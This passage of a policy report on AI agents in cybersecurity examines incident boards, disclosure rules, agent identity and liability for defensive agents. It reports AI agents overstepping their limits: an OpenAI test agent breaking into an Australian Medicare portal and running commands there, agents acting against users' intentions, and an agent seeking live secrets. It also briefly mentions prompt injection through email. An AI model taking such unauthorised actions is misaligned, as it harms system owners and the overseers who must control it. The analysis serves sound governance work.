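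The Microsoft review, published in April 2024, shows what such a board can achieve. Hackers had used a stolen signing key to read the mail of 22 organisations, including parts of the US government. The board called the intrusion preventable and criticised Microsoft's security culture. Microsoft had published a likely explanation of how it lost the key. It told the board in November 2023 that this explanation was inaccurate, but corrected it publicly only in March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. The outside researchers at OpenAI were not in a comparable position to press for a correction.

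The board also had serious weaknesses. It could not compel anyone to give evidence. Biden had ordered it to start with the SolarWinds espionage campaign, but it reviewed Log4j instead and never produced a SolarWinds report. Its private-sector members had other jobs, some with competitors of the companies under review, so they sometimes had to recuse themselves.

In January 2025, the Trump administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including this board. The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies, and the dismissals halted its review. A board created by executive order can also be abolished by one, even during its most important investigation.

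A law could give a new board a budget, fixed terms for its members and the power to demand evidence. This would help, but it would not fully protect the board from political interference. Trump removed a member of the National Transportation Safety Board in May 2025, although Congress had created that board by statute. Interference would be more visible if Congress or several agencies could open an investigation and the board had to publish its findings.

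There is a reasonable case against a new institution. A small board could not look into every incident. The Decoder reports that METR's review of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Most of these did not need a national inquiry. Investigations also take time. The Microsoft review took about seven months, while METR and Redwood published within seven weeks of the attack. Companies that feared a public report might write less down.

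These objections are reasons to give the board a narrow remit rather than to have no board. It could take only cases with serious effects on several organisations, leave the rest to companies and their auditors, and publish early findings while the full inquiry continues. Its most urgent power would be to order everyone involved to preserve their logs within hours, before they delete old records or an agent alters the logs. It would also need its own analysts and computers so that it did not have to borrow a model from the company under investigation.

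The strongest reason to have such a board is that contests between agents involve several companies, while nearly all existing audits cover only one. In the wholesaler's case, a board could demand the defensive agent's log, the pharmacies' connection records and the cloud company's account of who rented the attacking server, then combine them into one timeline. It might find that the agent followed its instructions exactly and that the fault lay in its permissions, which allowed it to block 65,536 addresses without approval.

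## What must be disclosed, to whom and how soon?

The company that runs an autonomous agent is often the first to learn that the agent has done something wrong, and others can't investigate until they hear about it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. The agency that owned the site found out 12 weeks later, from an email OpenAI sent to a public inbox.

### The Medicare portal

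Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of official emails and messages to reconstruct an incident involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. During a test, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching public spending on medicine. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it turned to a statistics portal run by another, Services Australia, and found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed other files, and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

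Some reports give dates that differ by a day because eastern Australia was 17 hours ahead of California.

| Australian time, 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. (18 June in the US) | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. (9 September in the US) | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's security staff find the email in a daily check |
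| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, informs the Australian Signals Directorate and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |
| 24 September | The government makes it public |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary inquiry |

For the first eight weeks, which made up most of the delay, apparently nobody at either organisation knew about the break-in. Criticism has centred on the next four weeks, between OpenAI's discovery and its email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that staff had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have found the break-in without the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*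 (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government would also investigate why its own systems had missed it.

OpenAI says it now notifies the affected organisation even if it doesn't fully understand what happened. It also monitors models in real time during training, and alerted the New South Wales government to a later hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. A deadline of two or three days therefore seems realistic for a company that watches its agents closely.

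### Three things to disclose

OpenAI's email disclosed an incident. A company can also disclose, before anything goes wrong, that it uses an agent and what it permits the agent to do. Each kind of disclosure helps different people.

The pharmacies that the wholesaler's agent cut off needed to know that an automated system could block them and whom to call if it did. A sentence in the supply contract and a phone number on the error page would have told them. A large customer or a regulator might also want to see the agent's permissions, to judge whether it should be able to block 65,536 addresses without approval. After an incident, the organisation harmed needs to hear first, because it may be able to limit the damage.

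Existing law deals mostly with incidents, but the EU AI Act also requires providers to design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly know they are dealing with AI. This rule would cover an agent that phones a bank's call centre, but probably not one that silently blocks a pharmacy's connection.

### Who has to report an incident

The main reporting rules set quite similar deadlines but differ in who must report and what counts as an incident.

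| Rule | Who must report, and what triggers the duty | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU NIS2 Directive | An organisation in a covered sector that has a significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report a month later | National response team or regulator; affected customers where appropriate |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, since 11 September 2026 | A manufacturer, if attackers exploit a flaw in its product or a severe incident affects the product's security | 24 and 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix for a flaw, or a month after the notice for an incident | National response team and the EU cybersecurity agency, ENISA; users |
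| EU AI Act, most advanced general models | The developer, after a serious incident | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | The provider, after a serious incident | Normally 15 days; 2 or 10 for the gravest cases | National market regulator |
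| California's SB 53 | A developer of frontier models, after a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority in the 24-hour case |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A large frontier developer, after a critical safety incident | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
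| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, not yet law | A covered service provider, after an incident that has or could have a significant impact | First notice in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 | The sector's regulator and the NCSC |

If these notice periods had started for OpenAI on 12 August, a 24-hour notice would have been due on 13 August, a 72-hour notice on 15 August and a 15-day notice on 27 August. The company's email would have been too late for all three. However, probably none of the rules would have required OpenAI to give notice.

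Australia's data-breach scheme applies to personal information, and neither OpenAI nor the agency found evidence that the agent reached any. Even if it had, the scheme would have required the agency that held the data to disclose the breach. Officials told their minister that the break-in had low impact and no regulatory implications.

NIS2 could have applied if the portal had belonged to an EU government, because the directive covers central government bodies. An incident is significant under NIS2 if it causes severe disruption or considerable damage, or is capable of doing so. A break-in that lets an intruder run commands on a server arguably meets the second test, even if the intruder only reads a few files. The duty to report would still have fallen on the agency, which was the last to learn of the break-in. The agency told the Signals Directorate on the afternoon of 15 September, the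 day it confirmed the flaw. That would have met the 24-hour deadline if the time is counted from the confirmation, but would have missed even the 72-hour deadline if it is counted from when staff first read the email.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products that companies put on the market, so a flaw in a government's own website code would fall outside it. If the flaw had been in commercial software, the maker would have had to report it once it had reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" had exploited it without the system owner's permission. It is unclear whether "malicious actor" covers an agent whose developer never meant it to attack anyone. Regulators should settle this, because the flaw is just as dangerous to other users either way.

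Under the AI Act, a serious incident generally means death, serious injury, serious damage to property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights. Reading file names from a statistics portal is far less serious than any of these. The voluntary code, which OpenAI has signed, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models. But this break-in was minor, happened outside the EU and involved an unreleased model, so OpenAI could have argued that the code did not apply.

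California's SB 53 also sets a high threshold. Losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls can also count, but only if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The agent in June got round the portal's restrictions rather than OpenAI's. New York's law largely follows California's definition, so its shorter deadline would not have changed the outcome even if it had been in force.

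### What Britain may add

UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would make more organisations report more kinds of incident, and includes separate clauses on reporting to regulators and notifying customers. According to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026), the government in September widened the data that providers must consider when deciding whether to report. As introduced, though, the Bill did not generally cover central government departments, so a British version of the Medicare portal would probably have been outside it.

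On 12 October the AI minister announced work on better protection for essential services and a specialist team for major incidents involving agents. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that "We cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks. At that point, any duty to report might have fallen only on the operators of essential services, the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro. A week later the government tabled an amendment on AI incidents. Secondary legislation and consultation with industry will follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

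Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes the amendment as giving the government broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and impose sanctions if they refuse. The Bill could cover a developer as a "critical supplier" if, for example, an energy company used its model. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes the clause more narrowly, as letting the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent.

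Both are opinion pieces, and Miller has an interest in stricter rules because his company monitors AI agents. But he reports that when the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of an incident the clause would cover, during the Commons debate in late November, the minister said he might have to write to her. The Medicare break-in looks like an obvious example of lost control. However, OpenAI did not supply the portal, so a power that reached developers only through the organisations they supply could miss a similar case in Britain. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reports that at the end of November the government was still only planning to pass the Bill.

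### A duty to tell the owner

These laws leave a gap between minor break-ins and catastrophes. A duty to notify would cover much of it. A company whose agent gets into someone else's system without permission would have to tell the owner within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened, however small the damage. A deployer whose defensive agent wrongly cuts off another organisation should have to give it the same notice, and sooner if service is still down.

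NIS2 already does part of this second job. Its definition of an incident includes any event that compromises a service's availability, so an outage caused by a defensive agent can count. But the directive doesn't list medicine wholesalers by name, and would apply to the one in the example only if its government had designated it as critical. Even then, the pharmacies would get notice only if the outage was significant.

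The recipient matters as much as the deadline. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where it was unread for more than 35 hours. If OpenAI had also sent it to the country's cybersecurity agency, it would have reached people who know how to find a system's owner. National cybersecurity agencies could publish one address for urgent reports about AI agents and staff it at night.

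A reporting deadline that starts at discovery also gives companies a reason not to look for incidents. Information Age reports that by October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents with its agents, and was spending over $500,000 a day on a review of about 50 petabytes of data. A smaller developer could skip such a review, save the money and never have anything to report. The law could require companies to monitor agents that can reach the internet, and to state in each report both when the access happened and when they discovered it.

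Quick reports will contain mistakes. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that on 24 September Albanese said he knew of three other websites that agents might have interacted with. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government sites. A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026) warns that early accounts "tend to harden into the record", and that errors in an AI tool's analysis can end up in reports to regulators. Staged reporting reduces this problem because the first notice only needs to warn the recipient. If the law also let companies correct an early report without penalty, they would have less reason to wait until they were certain.

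Near misses are harder to legislate for. Miller describes how one of his own company's agents tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems. The company's defences stopped it, so there was no incident to report. Regulators would be overwhelmed if companies had to report every blocked attempt, but with no reporting requirement they would learn about a common fault only after it had hurt someone.

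Since 1976, American aviation has had a voluntary scheme in which pilots and others report near misses to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise a pilot for an accidental violation reported within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA can't punish pilots, so they can be frank with it. A similar scheme for agents would need an equally neutral host, and the NCSC would suit this role better than a regulator that can impose fines.

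### Which agents belong to customers?

Reporting an incident depends on knowing whose agent was involved. American banks often can't work out whose it was, as the two senators told Clayton. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, traces much of the problem to customers who give AI assistants their usernames and passwords, although most banks' rules require a human to log in. Some agents have also phoned call centres or seemed to act without instructions.

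Most of this comes from unnamed sources. Morgan Stanley said it had not observed "rogue AI agents" on its platforms, but it has begun to block third-party agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi restrict them. The problem doesn't require any hacking. Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) gives the example of Meta's assistant Muse, which connects to accounts through the data-sharing service Plaid to analyse a customer's spending. A bank may be unable to tell an assistant using a customer's password from a thief using it.

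Many banks are moving towards read-only access, which lets an agent see balances but not move money. This limits the damage an agent can do, though a hostile one could still copy the customer's financial history. Read-only access also doesn't identify who is running the agent.

### How an agent could prove who sent it

A cryptographic identity would serve the agent better than a password. It uses two mathematically linked keys. The private key is kept secret and used to create signatures, which anyone can check with the public key.

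1. Registration: the company that runs the agent creates the keys and registers the public one with an issuer, which checks who the company is.
2. Permission: the customer logs in to the bank in person and allows that agent to do certain things, such as reading balances until 31 December.
3. Signing: the agent attaches a signature to each request it sends.
4. Checking: the bank verifies the signature, confirms that the issuer hasn't withdrawn the identity, and checks that the customer's permission covers the request.

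In the third step the agent computes

signature = Sign(private key, request + time + random number)

If anyone changes the request in transit, the signature no longer matches. The time and the random number stop a thief from reusing a valid request. The customer never hands over a password, and the bank can cancel one agent's access without locking the customer out. Much of the technology exists, including a standard for signing web requests that the internet's main standards body published in 2024.

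A valid signature proves only that the sender had the private key. If a criminal tricks a customer's agent into making a payment, for instance with instructions hidden in an email, the agent will sign that request too. Criminals can also steal keys. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that a misconfigured database at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, exposed 1.5 million login tokens. They also report that about 17,000 people were behind those 1.5 million agent accounts. A system that gave each agent an identity but did not record the person or company behind it would be of little use to an investigator.

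Attackers have no reason to identify their agents honestly, since that would help the police find them. They can use a stolen password and imitate a human customer. A bank therefore can't use signatures to recognise hostile agents directly, but it can use them to rule out many harmless ones.

Suppose a bank handles 10,100 agent sessions a day, of which 100, or about 1 percent, are hostile. If 95 percent of the 10,000 legitimate agents carry a signature and the attackers don't, 600 sessions are unsigned, and about 17 percent of those are hostile. The bank can examine those 600 much more closely, but it would be wrong to treat every unsigned agent as an attacker, because 500 of them belong to customers.

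Identifying agents would be most useful in accidents, when the operator has no wish to hide. If OpenAI's agent had signed its requests, Services Australia could have told from its logs whose agent it was, although someone would still have had to notice the break-in. If pharmacies' ordering software signed its requests, a wholesaler could recognise the software and keep it connected while blocking the surrounding addresses.

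The issuers would gain considerable power, and so would the banks that choose which issuers to trust. A bank could reject a rival's budgeting tool and claim security as the reason. Published criteria for accepting an identity would make this harder.

### How much should outsiders see?

A defender that publishes its agent's rules may help attackers. If the wholesaler revealed that 50 failed logins from neighbouring addresses trigger a wide block, a criminal could rent servers with addresses near the pharmacies' and fail to log in 50 times, causing the wholesaler's own agent to cut the pharmacies off. But if the wholesaler keeps the rule secret, the pharmacies can't object to it until it has harmed them.

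Security engineers have long distrusted secret rules. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy knew how it worked, as long as the key stayed secret. A defence that fails as soon as someone learns its rules was probably weak already. But a defensive agent's exact thresholds are more like the key than the design, so the deployer may have reason to keep them private.

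Secrecy helps less when an attacker can easily discover the hidden information by experiment. If a login page locks after some number of attempts between 1 and 1,024, an attacker who halves the range with each test can find the number in about ten tests, spread over ten rented IP addresses, so hiding it gains the defender very little time. Secrecy is more useful for the location of a decoy file, because an attacker who tests the wrong file sets off an alarm. A deployer should keep the locations of its decoys secret, along with its list of unrepaired machines.

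Outsiders rarely need such details. The pharmacies need to know what kinds of action the agent can take, who can reverse a block and how often it makes mistakes. None of this helps an attacker much. Similarly, Britain's corporate governance code requires companies to report on their controls but not to include specific technical details about cyber defences, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). SB 53 lets large developers redact their published safety plans to protect trade secrets or security, but they must keep the full version for five years and, as far as they safely can, describe what kind of material they removed and why.

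| | Who can judge the agent's rules | What attackers may learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Anyone, before the agent does harm | Thresholds to avoid or trigger | Companies may write vague rules to reveal less |
| Confidential filing with a regulator | The regulator | Little, unless the filings leak | The public can't tell whether the regulator checks them |
| Aggregate statistics | Nobody directly; the public sees results and trends | Very little | Totals can hide serious harm to a few |

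Confidential filing is the best way to have someone outside the company examine the thresholds themselves. It requires a regulator with enough technical staff to question what it receives. A collection of every hospital's defensive rules would also be a tempting target for spies, though the regulator could reduce that risk by inspecting the most sensitive parts on the deployer's premises rather than keeping copies.

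Confidentiality should also end at some point. In the Medicare case, a security official at Services Australia wanted OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. Silence protected the portal while the flaw was open, but mostly protected the investigation after the agency took the portal offline on 15 September. The public heard nine days after the shutdown, and the full timeline emerged only in November, after a senator asked for the documents. A rule could require publication once the owner has repaired the flaw, or after a fixed period such as 90 days unless a regulator agrees to extend it.

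Statistics are the least informative kind of disclosure, and they are easy to misread. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*. Attacks may well have risen sharply, but organisations were probably also more alert to them after the warnings about ARTEX, and the article gives no numbers. California's emergency office must publish anonymised totals of critical safety incidents every year from 2027. Because the threshold for a critical safety incident is so high, those totals may be close to zero even if agents break into dozens of websites.

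A count is also hard to interpret without something to compare it with. TechRadar's *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts* notes that the chief executive of the brokerage Charles Schwab now expects a daily report on how many agents his company has blocked. A high number could mean that Schwab stops many thieves or that it turns away many customers. It would be more informative to publish how many blocks were mistaken and how long the company took to reverse them.

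Even an error rate can mislead. If the wholesaler's agent makes 2,000 blocks in a year and 20 are mistakes, its error rate is 1 percent, which sounds tolerable. But if 18 of those mistakes cut off the same chain of pharmacies, that chain has a serious problem that the overall rate doesn't show. The wholesaler should therefore also publish the largest number of mistaken blocks that any one customer suffered. It could do this without naming the customer or revealing any of the agent's thresholds.

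## Who answers for the damage when a defensive agent gets it wrong?

Suppose the pharmacies have established that the wholesaler's agent blocked 65,536 addresses to stop an attacker, that one of those addresses was theirs, and that they lost $600,000 in sales as a result. They want compensation. The wholesaler, as deployer, gave the agent its permissions. A security vendor built the agent and chose its default thresholds. A managed service provider, an outside firm that monitors the network, had an analyst on duty. The model's developer had released an update a week earlier that changed how the agent interpreted failed logins. The wholesaler's insurer made none of these decisions but may have to cover the loss.

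All of them except the insurer can plausibly blame one another. Under liability law, responsibility usually falls on someone who made a decision, but nobody decided to block the pharmacies. Yazdinejad and colleagues point out that even the US government's voluntary framework for managing AI risk depends on investigators being able to trace an action to a person who chose it at the time.

Since January 2026, California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI acted autonomously. None of these companies can therefore blame the agent there, but a court would still have to divide the loss among them.

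### The CrowdStrike outage

Court decisions about defensive agents are hard to find. The nearest precedent is the outage of 19 July 2024, when the US security company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update for Falcon, its program for detecting intruders. The update made Falcon look for a 21st piece of data when it had only 20, which crashed Windows. According to ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed*, more than 8.5 million computers went down, at an estimated cost of $5.4 billion to the companies affected. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand.

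A faulty update to CrowdStrike's Falcon caused the failure. No AI model chose to shut anything down, and Falcon did not mistake a customer for an intruder. The case is still useful because a defensive product with deep access to its customers' machines disabled those machines before anyone could step in, and much of the loss fell on people who had never dealt with CrowdStrike.

### Delta's lawsuit

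Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days and puts its losses at over $500 million, according to AJC's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026). Its contract with CrowdStrike may prevent it from recovering most of that. The company's lawyers said in August 2024 that the contract capped CrowdStrike's liability in the single-digit millions of dollars. Ilia Kolochenko, who runs the security firm ImmuniWeb, told Security Management that most security vendors' contracts exclude or cap these damages, so a customer can win in court and still spend more on the case than it recovers.

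Delta sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024. CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies* lists the claims, including breach of contract, computer trespass, fraud, product defect and gross negligence. The gross negligence claim may be Delta's best way around the contract's liability cap, since Georgia courts generally don't let a contract excuse gross negligence. But Delta would have to show that CrowdStrike failed to take even slight care, which is harder than proving ordinary negligence.

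On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled that Delta could try to prove CrowdStrike was grossly negligent, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). She relied on Delta's allegation that testing the update on one computer would have revealed the error, as AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* reports. At that stage of a lawsuit a judge must read the allegations in the plaintiff's favour, so the ruling is not a finding against CrowdStrike.

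The judge also let Delta pursue its computer trespass claim, but reports disagree about the rest. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* says she threw out the fraud, product liability and deceptive practices claims. It also says her ruling suggests the contract will cap any damages. ch-aviation says everything survived except two claims that Delta had withdrawn. CrowdStrike's own filing says only that she granted its motion to dismiss in part.

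CrowdStrike has sued Delta in return, arguing that the airline cancelled so many flights because of its own negligence. CrowdStrike and Microsoft both say that Delta ran outdated systems and turned down offers of help, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. The argument has some force, because United Airlines had the same faulty update and cancelled only about 1,500 flights. A deployer that can't recover quickly makes a vendor's mistake more expensive, and a court could reduce the deployer's damages for that reason.

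In its report for the quarter to 30 April 2026, CrowdStrike said the two sides were still gathering evidence, and AJC reported in June that both suits were pending. Almost two years after the outage, two large companies with a written contract and expensive lawyers still did not know who should pay. A pharmacy chain would probably have settled or given up by then.

### Who has paid so far

Airline passengers who had no contract with CrowdStrike sued the company over its outage. A federal judge in Texas dismissed their case in June 2025 because the Airline Deregulation Act overrides such claims, according to Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*. In September 2026 a passenger asked the US Supreme Court to hear a proposed class action, according to *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit* (Curley, 2026).

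That Act would not stop the pharmacies from suing, but courts in many US states don't compensate purely financial losses that a stranger causes through carelessness. The pharmacies could sue the wholesaler under their supply contract, but would have a much weaker case against the vendor or the model's developer. A patient who became ill without insulin would have a stronger claim, because negligence law covers physical injury.

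By the end of April 2026, CrowdStrike had recorded about $196 million in expenses from the outage, after insurance, which is under 4 percent of the estimated $5.4 billion loss. This is only a rough measure of the vendor's share, because it leaves out the concessions CrowdStrike made to keep customers, and the Delta case could still increase it. But a vendor that pays so small a share has less financial reason to test its updates than the damage would justify, although it also has a reputation to protect.

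Insurers covered CrowdStrike losses faster than any court did. *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (Insurance Business, 2026) describes United's complaint against one insurer, Homesite. United calculated its covered loss at $113.7 million, bore the first $50 million itself, and says seven insurers then paid their full limits. Homesite refused to pay its $5 million share. According to Romero's *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered* (2026), Homesite has asked a court to rule that it owes nothing, because it thinks United would be recovering the same loss twice.

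The dispute is over $20.4 million that United spent on meals, hotels and payments for stranded passengers. United says federal rules required it to look after them and that its policy covers such compensation. The passengers got help within days, without having to prove carelessness, because the airline already had a duty to them. The pharmacies would be in a similar position if the wholesaler's supply contract promised a fixed payment for each hour of wrongful blocking.

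### Matching blame to duties

Investigators could assign responsibility more easily if each party's duties were written down before anything went wrong. Kang and colleagues propose a record with four entries for every party *x*:

RADE(*x*) = ⟨role, authority, duty, evidence⟩

They fill it in for three of the parties.

| Role | Authority | Duty | Evidence it must keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer, through its security supervisor | Take back control, halt the agent or suspend its level of autonomy | Write and update the agent's operating domain, approve high-impact actions, rehearse overrides and rollbacks | Versions of the domain; records of approvals, drills and halts |
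| Security vendor | Issue urgent safety updates, warn of declining performance, withdraw response plans | Test the agent within its domain, disclose known limits, deliver updates on time | Model and policy versions, test reports, proof of updates |
| Managed service provider | Hold back actions that await approval, trigger an incident report | Monitor as agreed, preserve data, cooperate with investigators | Logs of escalations, service reports, a record of handing over evidence |

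After an incident, investigators find out which safeguard failed and who could have prevented or detected the failure. The deployer answers for a poorly defined operating domain, updates it didn't install or missing logs. The vendor answers for an unsafe update to the model, policy or response plan, and a cloud company answers for failing to deliver the evidence it holds.

The developer of the underlying model has no separate row because Kang and colleagues group model suppliers with security vendors, though the two are often different companies. A vendor that rents a model may not know that the developer has changed it, so their contract should require the developer to give notice of changes that could affect the agent's decisions.

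### Seven conditions for a safe harbour

Kang and colleagues also set out a "Mitigation Safe Harbor", a list of seven conditions for judging whether a deployer took due care. A deployment qualifies only if it meets all seven.

1. Domain: the deployer has declared a dated version of the operating domain and a list of forbidden actions.
2. Human review: people authorise high-impact actions beforehand and can review them within a set time.
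3. Independent evaluation: testers have attacked the agent, and have also run it in "shadow mode", where it makes decisions but doesn't carry them out.
4. Logging: a tamper-evident log records the agent's inputs, versions, scores, commands and overrides.
5. Updates: the deployer installs safety-critical updates within the vendor's deadline.
6. Overrides: staff have several ways to stop the agent and rehearse rollbacks on a published schedule.
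7. Reporting: the deployer reports incidents after 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days.

The scheme organises the evidence that a court, regulator or insurer would need to judge how careful the deployer was. Despite its name, it doesn't offer legal immunity.

The fifth condition shows how hard it is to write such a list well. A company that tested CrowdStrike's July 2024 update before installing it would have avoided the crash. A strict deadline encourages companies to install updates quickly, so it should leave them time to try an update on a few machines first.

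### Scoring the migration incident

The same scheme includes a formula for how strongly the evidence points to the deployer:

*L* = α × (action outside the domain) + β × (1 − *P*) + γ × (safe harbour violated)

Each of the two yes-or-no terms is 1 if true and 0 if false. *P*, the intervention probability, is the chance of a timely human override. Policymakers set the weights α, β and γ, which can't be negative. A higher *L* means a stronger case for holding the deployer accountable. Investigators can check each term against a document: the written domain, the records of how quickly staff responded, or the evidence for the seven conditions.

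In the migration incident described earlier, the agent mistook an approved bulk renaming of files for ransomware and shut down a customer-facing service. Nobody had entered the migration in its operating domain, so the action fell outside the domain. Set all three weights to 1 and *P* to 0.92, and assume that no safe-harbour condition failed:

*L* = 1 + (1 − 0.92) + 0 = 1.08

If a condition failed, the score rises to 2.08. These numbers are only illustrative, because Kang and colleagues don't specify the weights or an intervention probability for the incident.

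The gap between the two scores depends on a debatable judgement. Kang and colleagues treat the missing migration only as an error in the domain, but a lawyer for the affected customers could argue that a domain without the migration also fails the first safe-harbour condition. That single omission would then almost double the score.

Kang and colleagues also fault the supplier for not testing how the agent handles unusual data, and the infrastructure provider for how it delivered logs. *L* covers neither, because it measures only the deployer's accountability. Their remedies are more useful than the score. They say the agent should advise rather than act when it lacks current information about planned changes, need two independent signs of ransomware before isolating a server, and lose its authority after repeated false alarms on the same kind of machine.

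A more serious weakness is that a deployer can lower its score by defining its agent's domain broadly. The wholesaler had authorised its agent to block 65,536 addresses, so the block fell inside the domain. With no failed condition and the same weights and probability, the wholesaler would score only 0.08, even though its permissions were the main cause of the pharmacies' loss. Someone outside the company would have to judge whether the domain was reasonable.

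Kang and colleagues call the formula a measurement model, not a way to calculate damages. It leaves out the size of the loss, so an outage that cost $5,000 could score the same as one that cost $5 million. They have applied it only to imagined incidents and have not tested it on a working security team.

### How liability rules change a deployer's choices

#### Strict liability

Under strict liability, the wholesaler would pay for any harm its agent wrongly caused, however careful the wholesaler had been. The pharmacies would have to prove only that the agent caused their loss. The wholesaler would have a reason to consider the pharmacies' losses when it set the agent's thresholds, and to choose narrower responses.

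A deployer that has to pay for every mistake its defensive agent makes might switch the agent off, even if the agent prevents more harm than it causes. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent prevents $3 million of harm a year, of which $1 million would have fallen on the deployer and $2 million on its customers and suppliers. The agent's mistakes cost those customers and suppliers $1.2 million. Everyone together is $1.8 million better off with the agent running, but the deployer gains $1 million and pays out $1.2 million, so it saves $200,000 by turning the agent off. The deployer loses money because it pays for the harm its agent does to others but earns nothing for the harm the agent prevents to them. It would have a reason to keep the agent on if it were also liable for intrusions that spread from its network.

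A 2024 EU directive imposes a form of strict liability on software makers for defective products they put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury and some damage to property and data, and only individuals can claim. A patient harmed by a defective agent might recover damages from the vendor, but the pharmacies could not claim their lost sales.

#### Negligence

Under negligence, the wholesaler would pay only if it had failed to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as an inequality. A party is negligent if it skipped a precaution for which

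cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the loss

Suppose having an analyst approve every wide block costs $30,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $600,000 mistake by 10 percentage points. That saves an average of $60,000 a year, so skipping it would be negligent. A second night analyst who cost $100,000 and cut the chance by another 2 points would save only $12,000, so the wholesaler could reasonably do without one. Delta's complaint about CrowdStrike's testing follows the same reasoning, since trying an update on one computer costs almost nothing.

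Careful deployers can keep their agents running under this rule. But the pharmacies would have to prove carelessness from logs the wholesaler holds, and courts have no settled standard for how carefully a company must supervise an agent. Deployers may copy one another, or may have an analyst approve hundreds of actions a day so they can tell a court that a human was in charge.

#### A statutory safe harbour

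Robert Knake, a former deputy national cyber director at the White House, proposes a safe harbour for software makers. A company would be liable for a bad outcome only if it had not done certain basic things, such as using the latest secure version of an open-source package. He told the Harvard Gazette that making companies responsible for every harmful error "will kill off software development". Knake is a partner in a firm that invests in security companies, so he has an interest in limiting their liability, but his objection to liability for every error is still reasonable.

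A legislature could extend the idea to deployers by turning something like Kang and colleagues' seven conditions into law. Deployers would know in advance what they had to do, and fear of a lawsuit would be less likely to keep a useful agent switched off, but they would have little reason to do more than the law required. James Mickens, who spoke on the same panel as Knake, thought such a scheme would be hard to set up because the law would have to define which hardware and software complied while the threats kept changing.

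California considered a related idea in an earlier version of its bill SB 813, which would have given AI developers a defence against some civil claims if an approved private body had certified their systems, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The governor signed the bill in September 2026. The office of its sponsor, Senator McNerney, describes it as a voluntary framework for independent assessments of AI systems. The earlier defence was for developers, and assessing a model would in any case reveal little about whether a wholesaler had given its agent too much power.

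| | What the pharmacies must prove | What the wholesaler would probably do | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The agent wrongly caused their loss | Narrow the agent's permissions, or switch it off | Attacks spread because defences are off |
| Negligence | The wholesaler was careless | Keep the agent on and document its precautions | Victims can't get or understand the evidence |
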